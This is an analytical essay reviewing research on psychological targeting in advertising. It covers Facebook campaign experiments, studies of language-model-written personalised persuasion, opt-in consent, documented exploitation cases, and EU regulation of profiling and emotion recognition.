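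Braun and Schwartz conclude that A/B tests cannot isolate the effect of an advertisement's content. Burtch and colleagues are more hopeful because they found that the imbalance disappeared when every version had the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding strategy and placement. Only three tests in their sample met the strictest conditions, but they found 17 more over two years and ran one of their own, with the same result. They do not claim, however, that such settings remove divergent delivery completely. The problem also occurs in academic research. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a field study using Meta's advertising system, the researchers' own checks suggested that the system had not distributed their advertisements at random.

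It is uncertain how much of this applies to the 2017 campaigns. To create a false matching effect, Facebook would have had to show the matched advertisements to likelier buyers than the mismatched ones, within both audiences. That is possible, but it is a more specific bias than favouring one advertisement. The equal click rates in the beauty campaign are mildly reassuring, although they don't measure who was likely to buy. The crossword campaign looks more vulnerable to this bias. It ran on Facebook, Instagram and a network of other apps and sites, and the matched advertisement reached about twice as many low-openness people (18,210) as the mismatched one (8,926). Less money was also spent on the mismatched one, so the counts alone cannot show whether Facebook was steering particular people to each advertisement.

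Controlling for age is unlikely to settle the matter. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023) tried to reproduce the results of 15 randomised experiments at Facebook using statistical adjustment alone. In half of them, every method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. They were measuring the effect of an advertisement rather than comparing two advertisements, but errors that large could easily account for a ratio of 1.54.

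If matched advertisements and Facebook's delivery software together increase sales, the retailer benefits whichever of the two is responsible. The cause matters more for the review, which attributes the increase to psychological fit.

### Messages written by language models

By 2017 software could estimate personality, but people still had to write the advertisements. In a 2024 paper, Matz and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 could write them instead. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the researchers gave the models very short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants mostly judged how persuasive the messages were or said how much they would pay. Nobody bought anything, and the personality scores came from questionnaires rather than digital footprints.

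In the first study, people higher in openness, conscientiousness and extraversion preferred the iPhone advertisements written for those traits, but agreeableness made no difference. In the second study, which used advertisements for Nike sneakers, neither agreeableness nor conscientiousness made a difference. Matching messages about exercise to whether people focus more on achieving gains or on preventing losses had no significant effect. Appeals for climate action worked better when they matched people's concern for loyalty, fairness or authority, but not purity or care. Across the paper, 20 of 33 effects were statistically significant and 30 were in the expected direction.

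Matching had weaker effects on how much people would pay than on their opinions. In one study, a person one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for an iPhone shown in the extraverted advertisement. Inferring profiles from digital footprints, at the typical correlation of about 0.4, would shrink this difference to roughly $13. When each participant saw only one version, as people do online, matching still raised ratings but no longer significantly affected how much they would pay.

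Matz and colleagues also tested whether telling people how the advertisements were made weakens the matching effect. They divided 471 participants into three groups. The first was told nothing, the second was told that an AI had written the advertisements, and the third was told that the AI had also tailored them to different personalities. The matching effect did not differ significantly between the groups. With only about 160 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also never told participants that a firm had profiled them personally, which might annoy people more. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for pop-up warnings.

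Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a smaller effect. They showed British participants ten political advertisements each and measured how far each person's openness was from the level of openness each advertisement was likely to appeal to. For real Facebook advertisements, each standard deviation of distance lowered the persuasiveness rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements, the effect was 0.03 points, and with GPT-3 it narrowly missed statistical significance.

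They estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they count someone as persuaded when a simulated rating crosses the middle of the scale, and people can find an advertisement fairly persuasive without changing their vote.

### Does tailoring beat a good generic message?

Most of these comparisons test a matched message against a mismatched one, so they have the same problem as the beauty campaign. A language model may write messages that persuade everybody, in which case the personal data add nothing. To find out whether the data help, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a generic one written by the same model.

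In their last study, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements for the most pronounced trait of each of 297 people, whose personality they had already measured, and compared these with generic ones. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised advertisement first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would spend $117 more. For sneakers, neither measure differed significantly. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalise, which is plausible, but two products are too few to test the idea.

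Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, also found a benefit. They had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes, against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. The odds were also about 49% higher than when GPT-4 lacked the information, but that result was only just significant (p = 0.04). GPT-4 without the information was not significantly more persuasive than a human without it, and human debaters gained nothing from having it.

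Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two larger experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. Outside the control groups, participants either read a single GPT-4 message, which was generic or tailored to their survey answers, or had one of two kinds of conversation with GPT-4. All four approaches shifted opinion, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. The tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one, even though the experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference. Argyle and colleagues note that Hackenburg and Margetts had also found little gain from tailoring.

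These results are much stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that personalisation makes it more persuasive. For single messages, the null result deserves more weight, because Argyle and colleagues had about 300 people per condition, while Salvi and colleagues had 150 in each of the two relevant conditions. GPT-4 could use personal facts throughout a debate in Salvi and colleagues' experiment but in only one message in Argyle and colleagues', which could explain the different results. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the messages, the generic and tailored ones made largely the same arguments, so the tailoring may have changed little beyond the presentation.

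Neither experiment used personality scores, so the Rome and sneakers test is the only one here that compares psychological tailoring with a generic message. The models are also old now. A better model might make better use of a profile, but it would also write a better generic message, so progress in AI does not necessarily widen the gap between tailored and generic messages.

### The review's research list

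Matz and Netzer wanted researchers to test matching in more domains and channels, and with more traits and outcomes. Since then, researchers have studied politics the most, though their experiments measured ratings and opinions, not votes. They have hardly tested charitable giving. The closest test is a hypothetical donation to a politician's campaign in the 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues, where people one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more out of $100 in response to messages that matched their politics.

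Experiments have tested messages matched to motivation and moral values as well as personality, with mixed results. None of them tested matched messages by email or in a shop. Of these experiments, only the 2017 campaigns measured purchases and installations, and they ran for no more than twelve days. They cannot show whether the extra customers came back, or whether an introvert who bought make-up after seeing a well-matched advertisement was still happy with it a month later.

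## Consumer benefit, exploitation and consent

The beauty retailer sold more make-up when its advertisements matched their audience, but nobody asked the buyers whether they were glad they had bought it. Matz and Netzer base their claim that customers also benefit on other research, very little of which involves digital footprints.

### What customers stand to gain

One promised benefit is relief from choice overload. Matz and Netzer cite a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, in which a tasting table in a grocery shop offered either 24 jams or six. About 30% of the people who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Later work suggests that this result was a special case. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments and found that extra options made almost no difference on average, although the results varied a lot. Alexander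 Chernev and colleagues concluded in a 2015 meta-analysis that overload occurs in some conditions, such as when options are hard to compare or shoppers don't know what they want.

A good preselection would help shoppers who don't know what they want, so a narrower version of the review's claim holds. But a bestseller list or a price filter also shortens the options, without needing a personality profile. It also matters who draws up the shortlist. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher who works with Matz, imagines a product search that shows only a few of hundreds of options and presents a sponsored one as persuasively as possible.

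The claim about happiness comes from a 2016 study by Matz, Joe Gladstone and David Stillwell. They analysed more than 76,000 bank transactions by 625 British customers who had taken a personality test, and found that people whose purchases fitted their personality better were more satisfied with their lives. Because satisfied people may find it easier to buy what suits them, the team added a small experiment with vouchers for a bar or a bookshop. Extraverts were happier than introverts after spending at the bar, and the reverse was true at the bookshop. This is decent evidence that people are happier when they buy things that suit them, but not that they benefit from messages matched to their personality, since a slogan written to appeal to introverts could still sell them a night out they won't enjoy.

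Matz and Netzer cite a 2007 meta-analysis in which Seth Noar and colleagues combined 57 studies of tailored health leaflets and letters. The average effect was a correlation of about 0.07, small for any one reader but useful across a whole population. The senders had generally tailored the material to what people told them about their habits and attitudes, such as whether they felt ready to quit smoking.

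The best evidence of a benefit came after the review. SaverLife, an American non-profit, challenged people with less than $100 in savings to put aside $100 within a month. Matz's team surveyed users' personality with their consent and wrote messages to match. Agreeable people, for example, read about keeping their loved ones safe. Matz told Coaching for Leaders (2025), a management podcast, that the team compared the tailored messages with one SaverLife had spent years refining. She reports in IMD's *The ethics of digital persuasion* (2025) that 11% of people who got tailored messages reached the goal, compared with 7% for the best generic campaign and 4% for no messages.

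This is the realistic comparison that the Facebook campaigns lacked. Matz gave the figures in an interview, without sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to say how reliable the four-point gain is. SaverLife also asked people about their personality directly. Once customers have agreed to a profile, a firm can give them a questionnaire, and using their digital footprints instead mainly saves them a few minutes.

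### What could go wrong, and what did

The review's casino and insurance examples are as hypothetical as its benefits, and they rely on the same information. A casino and a charity offering budgeting advice could both use the same list of impulsive people. Exclusion from insurance advertisements is harder to detect than targeting by a casino, because people don't know which offers they weren't shown. According to Publishers Weekly, Matz adds in her 2025 book *Mindmasters* that insurers might target anxious people and that banks might refuse loans to agreeable people, who default more often on average. Because profiles are often wrong about individuals, banks would refuse some applicants over a trait they don't have.

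Matz and Netzer also mention two real cases, without citing a source for either. One began with a May 2017 report in *The Australian* about a leaked document, in which Facebook executives told an advertiser how the company could detect when teenagers felt stressed, insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that the data were anonymous and aggregated and that it had never used this analysis to target advertisements, a denial the review repeats. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, has since contradicted that denial in her memoir *Careless People*, which, as the business academic Sam Kirshner recounts in the IMD article, claims that Facebook let beauty and weight-loss companies target teenage girls just after they had deleted a selfie. This is one former employee's account, but if it is right, the exploitation that Matz and Netzer feared was already happening.

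The Target story, which Charles Duhigg told in *The New York Times Magazine* in February 2012, is less well supported. A man complained to the manager of a Target store near Minneapolis that his high-school daughter was getting coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager rang to apologise again, the man admitted that she was pregnant. Duhigg attributed this to an employee who had taken part in the conversation, and he named neither father nor daughter. Target did have a model that estimated from purchases which shoppers were pregnant, because the statistician who built it described it to Duhigg. But Duhigg gave no evidence that the model, rather than a routine mailing, produced these coupons. Matz and Netzer present that link as fact. Pregnancy is also neither a trait nor a mood, so the case illustrates intrusive inference in general more than psychological targeting.

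### Does consent pay?

As a remedy, Matz and Netzer propose an *opt-in*, where a firm uses a person's data only if that person actively agrees. They argue that this is also in firms' interest, because most people dislike targeted advertising, privacy worries make it less effective, and people who feel in control click on ads more.

Consumers do dislike the use of their data, but how much depends on the purpose. The 2010 survey that Matz and Netzer cite included only about 300 people and covered advertising in general. In *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting* (LSE Business Review, 2019), Matz, Ruth Appel and Michal Kosinski quote a larger Pew survey from 2018, in which 75% of social media users accepted the use of their data to recommend events but only 37% accepted it for political messages. The claim about privacy worries has the weakest support, because the study by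 Goldfarb and Tucker measured the effect of a law rather than of the worries themselves.

Catherine Tucker's 2014 experiment supports the review less well than it first seems to. A charity was running Facebook advertisements, some of which mentioned personal details from users' profiles, when Facebook happened to introduce better privacy controls. Afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely to click on the personalised advertisements, while the response to the others stayed the same. But Facebook had not changed how advertisers could use people's data. Users responded to a feeling of control, and the controls were opt-outs, which leave profiling on until the user objects. A cynical firm could conclude that it should offer reassuring settings and keep using people's data as before.

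With a true opt-in, the number of people who agree matters a lot. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out of behavioural advertising. When Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission for tracking in 2021, analytics firms mostly estimated that between a quarter and a half of users agreed. Most people seem to refuse tracking when asked directly, even though nearly everyone leaves it on when that is the default.

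Suppose that profiling everyone without asking earns a firm an extra £1 per customer. If only a quarter of customers opt in, each of them has to bring in an extra £4 for the firm to do as well. Doubling the response, which is roughly what Tucker found, would be enough only if at least half of all customers opted in. This calculation leaves out the damage from a scandal, which is probably the review's best commercial argument for asking. But a firm that expects nobody to find out won't give the risk of scandal much weight.

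*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) suggests that targeted advertising is worth more to Facebook than to its users. In the experiment, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension, which for some of them replaced targeted advertisements with ones that Facebook had chosen for other people. These users' clicks on advertisements fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, and in the long run they spent 13% less time on Facebook. Yet the payment they would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks did not change. Facebook targets people on much more than personality, so psychological profiles can account for only part of the lost clicks and time.

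Opting in can work when the customer gets something in return. Matz's favourite example, described in the Remarkable People podcast interview *Sandra Matz*, is a campaign for Hilton. Travellers could connect their social media profile to an algorithm run by the University of Cambridge and receive a "traveler profile" with holiday suggestions. Hilton never saw the underlying data. People enjoyed the results enough to share them with friends. A company selling an everyday product, such as socks, would find it harder to make profiling this entertaining.

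### People nobody can ask first

Consent is a problem for the review's most appealing idea, advertisements that guide people with early signs of depression towards help. To show such an advertisement only to people who need it, a company must first examine their data for signs of depression. If it asks for consent only from the people it has flagged, it has already made the sensitive inference without their permission. Asking everyone beforehand is fairer, but many of those at risk will ignore the request. Matz points out on Coaching for Leaders that people with depression turn inward and find it hard to reach out.

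Matz's later version of the idea deals with much of this. People who know they have a history of mental illness would really opt in, by setting up a warning system on their own phone. It would compare their movements, calls and activity with their usual pattern, and could alert a relative or friend they had chosen in advance. Comparing people with their own past is also easier than judging strangers, and false alarms do less harm when they go to someone who can just ask if everything is all right. But the system would miss people who don't know they are at risk, even though she gives the large number of undiagnosed cases as a main reason for building such systems.

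Opt-in consent would not work for the emotion-reading billboard, which would have to scan everyone who passed to find out who had opted in. Phones could broadcast their owners' consent, but the camera would still film everyone else in the street. The review recommends opt-in, then presents the billboard as an exciting prospect in the next paragraph without noting the conflict. Matz later came close to acknowledging it when she told Coaching for Leaders, in a discussion of software that infers personality from photographs, that "there's no way that you can leave your face at home".

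A similar practice has already been challenged in court. In 2018 ViaQuatro, which operates a metro line in São Paulo, installed advertising screens with cameras that estimated passengers' age, gender and emotional reaction. A Brazilian consumer group sued because the company had not asked passengers for their consent, and a judge ordered it to switch the cameras off.

### Are warnings enough?

If firms cannot always ask, they could at least tell people that an advertisement has been tailored to them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Fabio Carrella and colleagues describe three experiments from 2023 and 2024, with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They chose people who scored particularly high or low on openness and showed each of them 15 real political advertisements as plain text. Five did not match the person's openness, five matched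 and had no warning, and five matched but came with a pop-up warning. In the later two experiments, the pop-up stated that the advertisement seemed to be written in a style meant to appeal to the reader and was probably psychological microtargeting.

| Experiment | Advantage of matched over unmatched ads (5-point scale) | Reduction from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 0.149 | 0.033 |
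| 2b | 0.171 | 0.063 |

The warning made a statistically significant difference only in the last of the three experiments, and barely did so there. Carrella and colleagues overstate the case slightly when they conclude that its effect was practically zero in all three. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the whole advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. In the last experiment, the only one whose participants had never taken part in such research, the warning removed more than a third of that advantage. So warnings leave most of the advantage in place, but they may reduce it somewhat.

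The participants had also knowingly answered a personality questionnaire, and the researchers told them that the targeting drew on such answers. People might react more angrily to a firm that had profiled them secretly. Some participants may have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, since it said that the advertisement suited them. Still, the results count against the idea that transparency alone will protect people. They also suggest that an opt-in offers limited protection, since someone who has agreed to psychological targeting, and knows when it is happening, may be nearly as easy to persuade as someone who hasn't.

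### How Matz's position has moved

The Cambridge Analytica case raised doubts about the opt-in idea soon after the review came out. About 270,000 people installed the personality app that supplied the firm's data, but the app also collected information about their Facebook friends. Facebook later put the number affected at up to 87 million, almost none of whom had given consent. Matz says on Remarkable People that she and her colleagues had helped the first journalists on the story, in Switzerland, to understand the science. She told Columbia Business School in 2020 that the criticism of the firm was "certainly justified", and that companies were deploying most predictive technology "behind people's backs". She thought then that public education should come first.

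In their 2020 paper on privacy, Matz and colleagues call the usual notice and consent outdated. They explain in their LSE Business Review summary that people cannot judge what they are agreeing to, because they don't know what a company could infer. Someone who shares their location may not know that it can reveal depression or poverty. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, they argue that a company violates privacy when it uses data for a purpose other than the one the person agreed to. They still favour opt-in, but now as a default built into products. They also raise the possibility of banning psychological targeting in political campaigns, a field the 2017 review had listed for further research.

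An opt-in does not guarantee informed consent if people cannot foresee what a model will infer about them. It protects people who do nothing, but those who click "agree" may still not understand what they are agreeing to.

When writing for managers, Matz has stayed closer to the review. *What Psychological Targeting Can Do* (Matz, 2023) advises firms to be transparent, obtain consent and collect as little data as possible. In an essay from the same year, however, she writes that nobody has the time or knowledge to protect their data alone. She proposes data trusts or co-operatives with a legal duty to act in their members' interests. At a Columbia Business School event about *Mindmasters*, she gave the example of MIDATA, a Swiss co-operative whose members grant medical researchers selective access to their data.

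By 2025 Matz was calling it "an illusion" that users could manage this burden themselves. In an interview with Cox (2025), *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, she admits to pressing "accept all" when her baby is crying. She suggests that regulators require opt-in as the default, but prefers federated learning, which trains a model on people's own phones so that the raw data never reach the company. She prefers it partly because data last longer than the managers who promise to protect them. Federated learning would reduce that risk but do less to prevent manipulation, because a phone could still infer its owner's mood and choose an advertisement to exploit it without sending data anywhere.

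Matz still holds the review's basic view that the same technology can help or exploit people, and she still supports opt-in. But she has largely given up the idea that firms will protect customers out of self-interest. She still believes that most companies mean well, but she told IMD that their leaders will always face choices in which customers gain and the company loses, or the reverse.

Matz's latest work applies these concerns to AI. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) reviews how language models can both identify what persuades a person and write the message, and ends with the ethical problems. Kellogg Insight lists isolation and limits on human choice among these problems, and notes that people confide in chatbots, which makes chat histories a revealing new kind of digital footprint. Matz also told CBS News that language models make people's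 decisions more alike because the models favour the most likely answer (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, 2026).

Companies have moved away from opt-in. According to Fortune (2026), Meta now allows targeted advertising based on people's use of its chatbots and does not let Meta AI users opt out. When Meta introduced the policy in December 2025, it excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

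### Consent and exploitation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires consent to be specific, informed and freely given through a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count. But a firm can sometimes profile customers for marketing without consent by relying on its own "legitimate interests", though it must stop if they object. The EU's top court limited this option in 2023, when it ruled that Facebook's interest in personalised advertising did not justify its extensive data collection without users' consent. Stricter rules cover health, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not personality. The court has held that these rules also apply when a company infers such information indirectly.

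Consent also has to be a real choice. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making European users either accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate from simulations that only about 17% of users would pay.

Some targeting is illegal on online platforms even when people agree to it. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, and from showing children any advertisement based on profiling. A platform therefore could not let a clinic target advertisements at users whose data suggest depression, even if the advertisements might help them. Since October 2025 a separate regulation has required explicit consent for targeting political advertisements online.

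The AI Act deals with exploitation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. Impulsiveness is not one of these vulnerabilities, so to stop a casino from targeting impulsive people, a regulator would probably have to use the Act's ban on manipulative techniques, which also requires significant harm. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with a few exceptions. It does not ban emotion recognition on billboards, but it requires operators to inform the people exposed to it, and data protection law applies separately to the images.
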